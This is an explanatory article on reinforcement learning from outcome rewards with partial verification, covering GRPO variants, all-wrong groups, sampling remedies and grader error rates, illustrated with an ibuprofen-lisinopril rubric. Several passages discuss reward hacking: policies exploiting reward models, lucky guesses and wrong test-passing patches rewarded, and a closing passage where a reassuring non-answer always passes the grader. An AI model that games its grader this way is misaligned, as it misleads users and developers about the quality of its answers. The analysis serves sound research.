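# Reinforcement learning from outcome rewards when answers can only be partly verified

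## What is outcome-reward training, and when is verification only partial?

Reinforcement learning from outcome rewards is a method for training language models. The model answers a question, a person or program scores the finished answer, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely. This happens late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from huge amounts of writing and, usually, to imitate good example answers. Imitation requires someone to write a good answer first, whereas outcome rewards only require a person or program that can recognise one.

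A program can easily check the answer to a sum by comparing it with an answer key, or check a short piece of code by running it against tests. No such program exists for medical advice, a research plan or a short story, so training has to rely on a weaker signal.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is anything that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and its actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that it writes one after another. In each round of training, the policy writes several complete answers, called *responses*, to a prompt. The responses differ because the policy picks tokens partly at random. A *grader* then gives each response a number, the reward. The grader may be a *checker* (a program that tests an answer by rule), a *reward model* (a model trained on examples of what people or AI systems preferred) or a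 *judge* (a language model that reads the response and scores it). The update then changes the policy's parameters to make responses with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. The next round uses the updated policy and new prompts.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines an outcome-level reward as a single score at the final step of the response, with zero at every earlier step. An error in the middle of a derivation therefore doesn't lower the reward if the final answer is right.

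*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning models. The version trained only by reinforcement learning went through 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. That makes about 5.3 million graded answers, far too many for human graders and enough that a slow grading program would hold up training. Over the run, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

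The mathematics behind the update fits on one line. This is the policy gradient in the form that *Sparsity Curse* (2026) uses, with a baseline subtracted from the reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r(x,y)$ its reward, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, writes that response. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the logarithm makes $y$ more probable. The update moves them in that direction if the reward is above the baseline $b(x)$, and in the opposite direction if it is below. The baseline is roughly the expected reward on this prompt. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates much less noisy.

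Somebody has to supply the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict it, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which takes the average reward of the *group*, meaning the $G$ responses to the same prompt. Each response then gets an *advantage*, a signed number that says how strongly the update should favour or disfavour it:

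$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response receives the same advantage. GRPO also clips each update to limit how far any one response can move the policy, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

The table gives worked examples for a group of four responses, first with one right answer and then with two. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

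| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Reward minus mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on which convention the software uses for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root changes the first row to +1.5 and −0.5. If all four rewards are equal, as in an all-wrong group, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

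The last column of the table shows a variant called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because the division gives extra weight to lopsided groups, where nearly every response succeeds or nearly every one fails. The division multiplies the advantages by 2.3 in the first row, by 2 in the second, and by about 4 when one response in sixteen succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, goes further and says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the odd one out, which gets 1.73, compared with 1 for a success in the even group. But the average size of the advantages is still slightly larger in the even group (1 against 0.87), so the division shrinks the relative gap between prompts without reversing it.

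However, dropping the division gives less weight to questions with many failures and a few successes, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that those rare successes may be valuable to learn from. In Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues also removed GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each response, a change that is easier to justify. With that averaging, each token in a wrong 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a wrong 100-token response gets, so the policy drifts towards long wrong answers.

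All of these formulas work the same way whether or not a response deserved its reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

### From preferences to checkers, and beyond them

Researchers used learned graders before they used checkers. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) is the usual starting point, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the approach to OpenAI's GPT-3. A reward model learned to predict which outputs human labellers would prefer, and PPO then trained the language model to score well on it. The labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced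 the reward model with a verification function and named the practice reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned none, on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program could test. *DeepSeek-R1* made the method famous two months later. Its developers did not use learned reward models for mathematics and code because policies learn to exploit them. For general requests they had no alternative, but they limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly addressed tasks that such checks don't cover. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied GRPO to medicine and science by having a judge grade responses against lists of criteria. A survey by Chen,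 Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, traces much of the interest in such lists to a "verification gap" in open-ended tasks.

### What can be missing from a check

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "only partially verifiable" when a prompt has several requirements and a response may meet only some of them, or when no single reference answer exists. The remedy depends on what the grader lacks, so it helps to specify what is missing.

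Even when the right answer is known, a rule may not recognise every correct way of writing it. For example, if the answer to a mathematics problem is one half, a checker that compares strings of characters may accept "1/2" and reject "0.5". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The same kind of rule would not work for a sentence of medical explanation, which can be correctly worded in many more ways.

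In other tasks the check is sound but covers only part of the answer. The standard example is a bug fix in a large program, where the tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. For 28.5% of them, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Even in formal proof, the proof checker Lean can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

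A short story has no agreed correct answer to compare it with, however flexible the comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to construct.

Other tasks can be verified, but too late to be useful for training. Running a year-long experiment would show whether the plan for it was good, but the training update needs a reward within minutes or hours. Much shorter delays also cause problems. DeepSeek's developers had tests for software engineering tasks but did little large-scale reinforcement learning on those tasks because the tests took too long to run. They said this was why R1 improved only modestly over its predecessor on software benchmarks.

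Verification can be complete even when a task has no single right answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes goals that can be met to different degrees, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. There is no correct speed, but a clock can measure every attempt. The training loop can use that measurement because the advantage formula accepts any number as a reward.

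People often say "subjective" when they mean "hard to check", but these are different problems. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats subjective disagreement as a separate source of uncertainty, and attributes the clean signal of verifiable rewards to its absence. It also notes that a task can have exactly one right output for every input and still be computationally intractable. Whether an experiment would work is hard to check but has a correct answer, so more time, money or expertise reduces the grader's error. A reader can quickly say whether a story's ending is moving, but the next reader may disagree. Asking a hundred more readers would give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but would not settle whose opinion the reward should follow.

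### One question, four criteria

A patient might ask, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure drug lisinopril?" The medical background is fairly settled. Lisinopril's label, available in the DrugCentral database, warns that drugs of ibuprofen's class may worsen kidney function, up to acute kidney failure, in patients who are elderly, short of fluid or already have weak kidneys, though the damage is usually reversible. It also warns that these drugs may weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure. That second effect looks small on average. *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure* found systolic pressure 3 mmHg higher with NSAIDs than with acetaminophen (paracetamol) among patients on lisinopril's class of drug or on calcium channel blockers. The NHS's *Taking lisinopril with other medicines and herbal supplements* tells patients to let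 their doctor know if they take ibuprofen.

Suppose the grader turns this into four weighted criteria, a list of the kind called a *rubric*.

| Criterion | Weight | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Names the risk to the kidneys | 5 | A reference answer or a judge |
| Names the possible rise in blood pressure | 3 | A reference answer or a judge |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor | 1 | A reference answer or a judge |
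| Stays under 150 words | 1 | A program |

A 90-word response that names the kidney risk but leaves out the rest scores 6 out of 10, while an all-or-nothing reward would give it zero.

A program can count words with one line of code, but it can't reliably grade the other three criteria by searching for keywords. A search for "kidneys" would accept "Ibuprofen is perfectly safe for your kidneys", which is medically wrong, and reject "This combination can cause renal failure", which correctly names the danger. A search for "blood pressure" is even less reliable, because the phrase is in the question and any response that begins by repeating the question would pass. "No need to bother your pharmacist" would earn the point for suggesting a pharmacist. Grading these criteria properly requires comparing the meaning of the response with a trusted text, or reading the response and judging it. A developer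 who insisted on program-checked rewards could use only one of the ten points, and the one-word response "Yes" would earn it.

The example also shows that whether a criterion is hard to check is separate from whether it is a matter of preference. A simple program can't check the kidney criterion, although no pharmacologist would call it a matter of opinion. The word limit is easy to check but is purely a preference, since some patients would be happy to read a 300-word answer. The weights are judgments too. The label ties the kidney danger mainly to particular groups of patients, so a doctor thinking of a healthy forty-year-old might give that criterion a weight below 5. The list also omits useful advice. Patient.info's *Can I take Lisinopril and Ibuprofen together?* recommends paracetamol as generally the safer choice, which is probably the most useful thing to tell someone with a headache,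 but none of the four criteria rewards an answer for saying so.

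## What breaks in binary-reward training when most answers fail?

A binary reward gives 1 to a response that passes and 0 to any other. Suppose a grader passes an answer to the ibuprofen question only if it meets all four criteria, and the policy meets each criterion half the time. If the criteria are independent, one answer in sixteen passes. Strict grading of a task with several parts can make success this rare even when the policy does much of the task well. GRPO learns by comparing responses to the same prompt, so when nearly all of them fail, there is often no passing response to compare with the others.

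In an all-wrong group, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero, however close some responses came to passing. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *What Broke & Why* describes a run on a task far beyond the base model, where the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for all 156 steps. A group in which every response passes also has zero advantages, but the policy has less left to learn on that prompt.

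### How often all the rewards in a group are equal

Let $p$ be the probability that a single response to a given prompt passes. If the policy samples $G$ responses independently, all of them pass with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{equal rewards})=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

For $G=8$ and $p=0.05$, the first term is negligible and the second is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. For $p=0.01$, the second term is about 92%. The table gives the chance that every answer in a group is wrong for several group sizes.

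| Chance that one response passes | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.002% | about 0 |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Putting the average success rate of a whole training set into this formula underestimates the share of groups with equal rewards. The formula is convex (its graph bends upwards), so its average over unequal values of $p$ is higher than its value at the average $p$ (Jensen's inequality). For example, if every prompt had a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would have equal rewards. If half the prompts had a success rate of 5% and the other half 95%, the average would still be 50%, but 66% of groups would have equal rewards.

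Real training sets look more like the second case. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both responses in a group of two get the same reward 90% of the time. If every prompt had the average success rate of 32.5%, that would happen only 56% of the time. The 90% is probably too high. The paper reports that 57.5% of prompts never succeeded and 22.5% always did, and all its figures are consistent with estimating each prompt's success rate from just two responses. In that case, 80% of the pairs actually matched, which is still far above 56%, and the formula raised this to 90% by counting half of the remaining pairs as matching too.

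Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 59% of groups would have equal rewards at $G=4$, 44% at $G=8$ and 17% at $G=64$. In a GRPO run with groups of eight, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, counted equal rewards in 58.8% of training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late, and they take this as a sign that the problem doesn't go away with training. However, their count combines all-wrong groups with all-right ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the share of equal-reward groups also rose, because the policy mastered more prompts. A rising share can therefore be a sign of success, so a developer needs to log all-wrong and all-right groups separately.

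In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at all-wrong prompts alone, which made up more than 35% of the prompts in their runs. They compared two variants of GRPO at a series of checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong prompts and relative test performance. This doesn't show that all-wrong prompts cause poor performance. A better policy fails fewer training prompts and also scores higher on tests, so the two would be correlated even if all-wrong prompts did no harm. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

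### When a single response succeeds

At $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, about a third of groups contain both passes and failures, and 83% of those contain exactly one pass. With $n_+$ passes and $n_-$ failures, the GRPO advantages simplify to

$$A_+=\sqrt{n_-/n_+},\qquad A_-=-\sqrt{n_+/n_-}.$$

A lone success among eight responses therefore gets an advantage of $\sqrt7$, or about 2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. In an evenly split group, the advantages are +1 and −1. So on hard prompts, the policy learns what to do, rather than what to avoid, mostly from single successes with large weights.

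The update for the whole group has a simple form, which Bay and Yearick derive. Let $s_i$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, the direction that makes response $i$ more likely. Let $u$ be the average of these directions over the $k$ passing responses and $v$ their average over the $G-k$ failing ones. The group's standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so each passing response has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each failing one $-k/(G\sigma)$. Adding everything up gives

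$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i s_i=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,(u-v)=\sigma\,(u-v),$$

because $k(G-k)/G^2$ is $\sigma^2$. The update moves the policy from the average failure towards the average success, and the standard deviation sets how far. If the algorithm skips the division, as Dr. GRPO does, the multiplier becomes $\sigma^2$.

For a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33 with one success and 0.5 with four. GRPO therefore gives the update from the one-success group two-thirds the weight of the update from the evenly split group. Without the division by $\sigma$, it gets 44% of the weight. The size of the update also depends on the distance between $u$ and $v$, which varies from group to group, although Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the size. When there is only one success, $u$ comes from a single response, so the update includes every accidental feature of that response's wording.

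When most responses fail, one that passes may have done so by luck. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, note that GRPO gives a lucky guess the same large weight as a sound derivation. A wrong answer that the grader accepts by mistake gets that weight too. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that guesses at random gets four of sixteen responses right on average. Free-form mathematics is less exposed, but by their count 56% of the problems in a standard training set of about 7,400 have answers from a small set of possibilities, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100. Always giving the most common answer, "2", scores 2.69% on the training set. The ten most common answers together must cover 20.6% of the problems, so picking among them at random would score about 2%. The paper reports 20.6% as the score for random picking, but a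 single attempt can't score that high when the best of the ten answers scores only 2.69%.

Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure $-n_+/n_-$. The ratio between the two advantages is the same as in GRPO, so the update for a mixed group points in the same direction and only its multiplier changes, from $\sigma$ to $k/G$. In a group of eight, the multiplier falls from 0.33 to 0.125 with one success and rises from 0.33 to 0.875 with seven. SignBalance therefore can't distinguish a guess from a derivation. It reduces the influence of guesses by making smaller updates on prompts where the policy rarely succeeds, but a real success is most informative on those same prompts.

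The results fit this trade-off. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, SignBalance raised the average over eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%. The largest gains were on multiple-choice tests, while the score on MATH-500, which has free-form problems, fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. The largest single gain, from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT mathematics, is probably four questions or fewer, because all the reported scores on that test are multiples of 1/64. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain shrank to one point, but the MATH-500 score did not fall. A 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with SignBalance averaged 37.8% on six question-answering sets, compared with 36.4% for the best of six earlier agents.

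### The gradient-starvation experiment

When every answer in a group is wrong, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves every advantage at zero, so an obvious fix is to stop subtracting the mean. Nie and colleagues tested this by giving every correct response an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. This is equivalent to subtracting a fixed baseline of ½ from each reward and doubling the result. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their comparison method subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. They label it "DrGRPO", although Dr. GRPO omits that division.

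| Method | Accuracy, G = 4 | Accuracy, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Group mean | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed +1 and −1 | 73.8% | 85.8% |

Each result for a trained model is an average over seven runs, except the last, which averages five. The paper analyses the log of one group-mean run at $G=4$. In that run, 69% of 800 groups had equal rewards within the group, with 55% all wrong and 14.5% all right. The paper concludes that subtracting the group mean leaves the policy with too little gradient, and that a fixed baseline restores it.

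The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion. For any constant $b$, the expected value of $(r-b)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is $\nabla_\theta p$, the direction that raises the success rate fastest, because the term with $b$ averages to zero. The +1/−1 rule therefore has an expected update of $2\nabla_\theta p$. The group mean isn't a constant, because it includes the response's own reward. But Bay and Yearick show that

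$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-m_i),$$

where $m_i$ is the average reward of the other responses in the group. Since $m_i$ doesn't depend on response $i$, it works like a constant, and the expected update is $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla_\theta p$. Without the division, then, subtracting the group mean leads in the same direction as a fixed baseline on average. The mixed groups make up for what the all-wrong groups fail to contribute, and a higher learning rate would take care of the difference in size. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight different prompts get, but for any one prompt the expected direction stays the same. Nie and colleagues themselves calculate expected updates of $1.425\,\nabla_\theta p$ for their group-mean method and $2\,\nabla_\theta p$ for the fixed baseline at $p=0.25$.

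The group-mean method loses samples, which makes each update less steady. The logged run had only four groups per update. If 69% of groups have equal rewards and the groups are independent, about 23% of updates contain no reward signal, and the average update has 1.2 useful groups.

But a fixed baseline can also make updates noisier. Under the +1/−1 rule, every failure pushes the policy at full strength away from the answer it wrote. If the failures have little in common, these pushes are mostly noise. On that assumption, a rough calculation for groups of four, leaving out the division, gives the two methods' updates equal variance at $p=0.25$, but gives the fixed baseline's updates about four times the variance of the other method's at $p=0.05$. If the failures share a fault, however, a push against one works against all of them, and the policy can learn quickly with a fixed baseline even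 from all-wrong groups.

The failures in this experiment may well have had a common cause. A score of 25.5% on grade-school arithmetic is suspiciously low for a recent 9-billion-parameter model. The main test looked for the final answer after a marker of four hash signs, and training cut responses off at 256 tokens. In an appendix, Nie and colleagues report a second test on 200 questions, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per response, in which the untrained model got 81.4% right on a single attempt. The model could evidently do the arithmetic, so its low score in the main test probably came from missing markers or answers that were cut off. In the second test, one checkpoint of the group-mean method scored 85.3% and one of the fixed-baseline method scored 93.2%, a gap of 8 points compared with 45 in the main test. Much of the headline result therefore seems to reflect how quickly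 each method taught the policy to finish and label its answers.

The recovery at $G=8$ is also hard to attribute to group size alone, because those runs accumulated gradients over twice as many batches before each update and limited responses to 192 tokens. When Nie and colleagues tested the $G=8$ models on MATH-500, the order reversed, with the group-mean method averaging 32.3% and the fixed baseline 29.3%. Individual fixed-baseline runs ranged from 21% to 43%. This experiment doesn't show that a fixed baseline teaches a policy to solve harder problems, though small groups do waste samples and a fixed baseline is easy to try.

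### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to sample more responses per prompt. At a success rate of 5%, it takes 59 responses to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and at 1% it takes 299. Bay and Yearick also calculate how large a group must be for its expected update to reach 95% of the size it would have in a very large group. This takes 11 responses at a success rate of 50%, but 69 at 5%. Sampling 69 responses for every prompt would therefore waste most of the responses to easier prompts.

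Larger groups help only on failing prompts that the policy can sometimes solve. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that most failing prompts are of this kind, so all-wrong groups mostly result from too few samples. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, solved 26.5% of a set of training problems on one attempt and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. But guessing inflates the 81.3% figure. If the answer is a whole number between −10 and 10, a policy that guesses evenly among the 21 possibilities is almost certain to hit it in 256 tries.

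ByteDance and Tsinghua University's *DAPO* (2025) keeps the group size fixed and discards every group whose rewards are all equal, since those groups provide no training signal. This method, called "dynamic sampling", generates groups for more prompts than the batch needs and continues until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. A 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 42% to 50% when the developers added this step to four other changes.

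The amount of extra generation depends on how often every answer in a group fails. At $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, the program has to generate about three groups for each one it keeps, and at $p=0.01$ about thirteen. *DAPO* argues that this needn't slow training much, because the slowest responses in a batch usually determine how long generation takes. But *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains models to rate image quality, found that dynamic sampling took 1.87 times as many responses and made each pass through the data about 40% longer, for small gains in accuracy, even though only 16% of its groups had equal rewards. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports over 25% more computing time per step and no guaranteed improvement.

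*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection, that dynamic sampling strengthens the penalties on wrong answers far more than the rewards for right ones. This is correct for the average wrong response. At $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, only 30% of wrong responses belong to a group with a success, so discarding the rest more than triples the average penalty. But within each remaining group, the rewards and penalties still cancel exactly, and the update is still $\sigma\,(u-v)$. Xiong and colleagues point out a more serious drawback, which is that the policy may never learn to solve the hardest prompts if the program keeps discarding them.

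Adaptive sampling generates more responses for prompts where most answers fail. One version of Reinforce-Ada keeps sampling from a prompt until it has collected a set number of successes. Another estimates each prompt's success rate from earlier rounds and gives harder prompts a larger share of the sampling budget. Xiong and colleagues report that training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same total number of responses. Zhang and colleagues start with eight responses per prompt, then add two at a time to all-wrong prompts until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This cut total computation by about 48% with no loss of accuracy. Part of the reduction comes from a separate change, training on an average of 4.6 responses per prompt instead of 16.

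Stopping at the first success means that hard prompts usually have only one correct response, which gives lucky guesses more influence. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) uses the same stopping rule, and when every response still fails, it replaces one of them with a correct response to the same prompt from earlier in training. This helps only with prompts the policy has solved before.

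Another option is to give the policy part of the solution. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this when every answer in a group is wrong. Its method, Adaptive Reference Guidance (ARG), shows the policy the beginning of a reference solution and lets it write the rest. If the result is correct, it replaces one of the failures, so the group has a correct answer to compare with the wrong ones. If all eight attempts fail, the reference itself goes into the group.

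The difficulty is choosing how much of the reference solution to reveal. With a longer beginning, the policy succeeds more often, but more of the finished text is something it would not have written itself, which makes the text harder to learn from. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues measure the distance between the resulting solutions and the correct solutions the policy would write unaided. Up to a small bounded term, this distance falls as the product $d_tS_t$ rises. Here $d_t$ is the probability that the policy correctly completes the solution from the first $t$ tokens of the reference, and $S_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the reference's ending, which is larger when that ending is less familiar. The best length to reveal is therefore not always the one with the highest success rate. Late in one run, the policy succeeded 44% of the time with about a quarter of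 the solution left to write (measured by $S_t$) and 24% of the time with about half left, but the product was larger with half left.

ARG found usable solutions for 66.0% of all-wrong groups, compared with 32.5% for eight more attempts without help. The effect on final ability is less certain. On 150 competition problems with twelve attempts at each, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with ARG solved 101 at least once, compared with 96 for plain GRPO, 90 for GRPO with the extra unaided attempts and 85 for GRPO with the reference inserted directly. Training with BREAD, an earlier method that also starts from part of a reference, resulted in 100 solved problems. Extra attempts seem unlikely to make training worse, so differences of five or six problems may be due to chance. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ARG's lead over plain GRPO was larger, at 105 problems to 94. The poor result for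 direct insertion fits the theory that text the policy would never have written is hard to learn from.

### When the policy never succeeds

A language model gives every possible text some probability, but if it succeeds only once in a billion attempts, no group of practical size will contain a success. Larger groups and adaptive sampling then only produce more failures, and dynamic sampling discards every group and never fills its batch.

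A fixed baseline still produces an update when every response in a group is wrong, but not a useful one. Nie and colleagues prove that, on average, these updates under the +1/−1 rule raise the chance that at least one response in a group succeeds, because lowering the probability of wrong answers leaves more for everything else, including right answers. However, the average update is proportional to $(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla_\theta p$, and $\nabla_\theta p = p\,\nabla_\theta\log p$ normally shrinks towards zero along with $p$. When $p is small, the update therefore pushes the policy away from whatever it wrote without favouring a correct answer over any other text. In their tests, the weakest model (Qwen3.5-2B, with a base score of 17.4%) gained nothing from the rule in 200 steps.

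Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested four other methods on a task that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved. The prompt describes a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten points each, and the model has to list the points on the path from the centre to the end of one arm. The methods were Dr. GRPO, two that give credit for individual steps, and one that rewards having at least one success among several attempts. All four scored zero on this task but worked on a smaller star, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

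The step-by-step methods failed because they score a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success, and that chance was zero before and after every step. Prakash and Buvanesh then let stronger models, which solved 65% and 85% of the large stars, finish the policy's partial answers. This produced a non-zero signal for 50% to 60% of steps, but the policy still learned nothing and often ended up repeating characters. With the method that rewards at least one success, large penalties for failure also drove the policy into repetition, even on a medium-sized star.

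Adding easier problems did work. When half of the training prompts were stars with five arms of five points, the policy learned those and then solved the large ones, with ordinary Dr. GRPO and the same reward. The easier problems had to require the same skill. With two-armed stars, the policy learned to explore two branches and then answer, which is useless when there are ten. With arms of only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to search. Partial credit can also get training started. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first rewarded programs for each test they passed, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards once some programs passed every test.

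## How accurate must a grader be for training to help?

The calculations so far assumed that the grader is always right. Real graders make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a bad response that the grader accepts, and a *false negative* is a good response that it rejects. "Good" here means that the response really does what the developer wants, whatever the grader makes of it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad responses that the grader accepts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good responses that it accepts, so the false-negative rate is 1 − TPR. *Youden's J*, a statistic from 1950, is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

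$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a grader that tosses a coin or accepts everything, and negative for one that is more likely to accept a bad response than a good one. Accuracy is a poor substitute for $J$ because it depends on how many of the responses are good. If only 5% are good, a grader that rejects everything is 95% accurate but provides no training signal.

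### Why J sets the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a grader whose errors are random, meaning that the chance of accepting a response depends only on whether the response is good. Let $g$ be the share of good responses to a prompt. The grader then accepts a share

$$q=g\,\text{TPR}+(1-g)\,\text{FPR}$$

of all responses. In a large group, the mean reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. An accepted response gets an advantage of $(1-q)/\sigma$ and a rejected one gets $-q/\sigma$. Since the grader accepts a good response with probability TPR, its expected advantage is

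$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{good}]=\frac{\text{TPR}\,(1-q)-(1-\text{TPR})\,q}{\sigma}=\frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma}.$$

The same steps for a bad response give $(\text{FPR}-q)/\sigma$. Subtracting one from the other removes $q$ from the numerator:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{good}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{bad}]=\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma}=\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

The size of this gap is different in small groups, but it still has the same sign as $J$. If $J$ is positive, the average update makes good responses more likely relative to bad ones. If $J$ is zero, the updates have no average direction, and the policy drifts randomly with sampling noise. If $J$ is negative, the policy gets worse as training continues.

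Suppose that 5% of responses are good, and that the grader accepts 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it accepts 45 of the 50 good ones and 285 of the 950 bad ones, so about 86% of the rewarded responses are bad. Bad responses get most of the rewards only because there are so many of them, and most of them still get a penalty. $J$ is 0.6, and the expected advantage is +1.21 for a good response and −0.06 for a bad one, so on average the policy moves away from bad responses.

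Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not what it eventually learns, and estimate that a grader with $J=0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. Their estimate leaves out the effect of $\sigma$. In the example, a perfect grader would produce a gap of 4.6 and the noisy one produces 1.3, so learning starts out 3.6 times slower, whereas $1/J$ would predict a slowdown of only 1.7 times. The difference arises because false positives make the rewards more varied, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the slowdown would be exactly $1/J$.

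Penalising the policy for drifting from a reference model also changes where training ends up. The policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and Rad and colleagues show that this point depends on $J$. A noisier grader therefore lowers the final accuracy, however long training lasts. With a negative $J$, the penalty prevents total failure, but the policy still ends up worse than the reference. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Audit-First VAPO* that clipping can shrink a harmful update but can't reverse it.

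### When one bad pattern always passes

Now suppose that 5% of responses repeat the patient's question and add a reassuring sentence, and that the grader accepts all of them. It accepts 26% of the other bad responses, so the overall false-positive rate is still 30% and $J$ is still 0.6. The expected advantages are now +1.42 for responses that repeat the question, +1.21 for good answers and −0.15 for the other bad responses.

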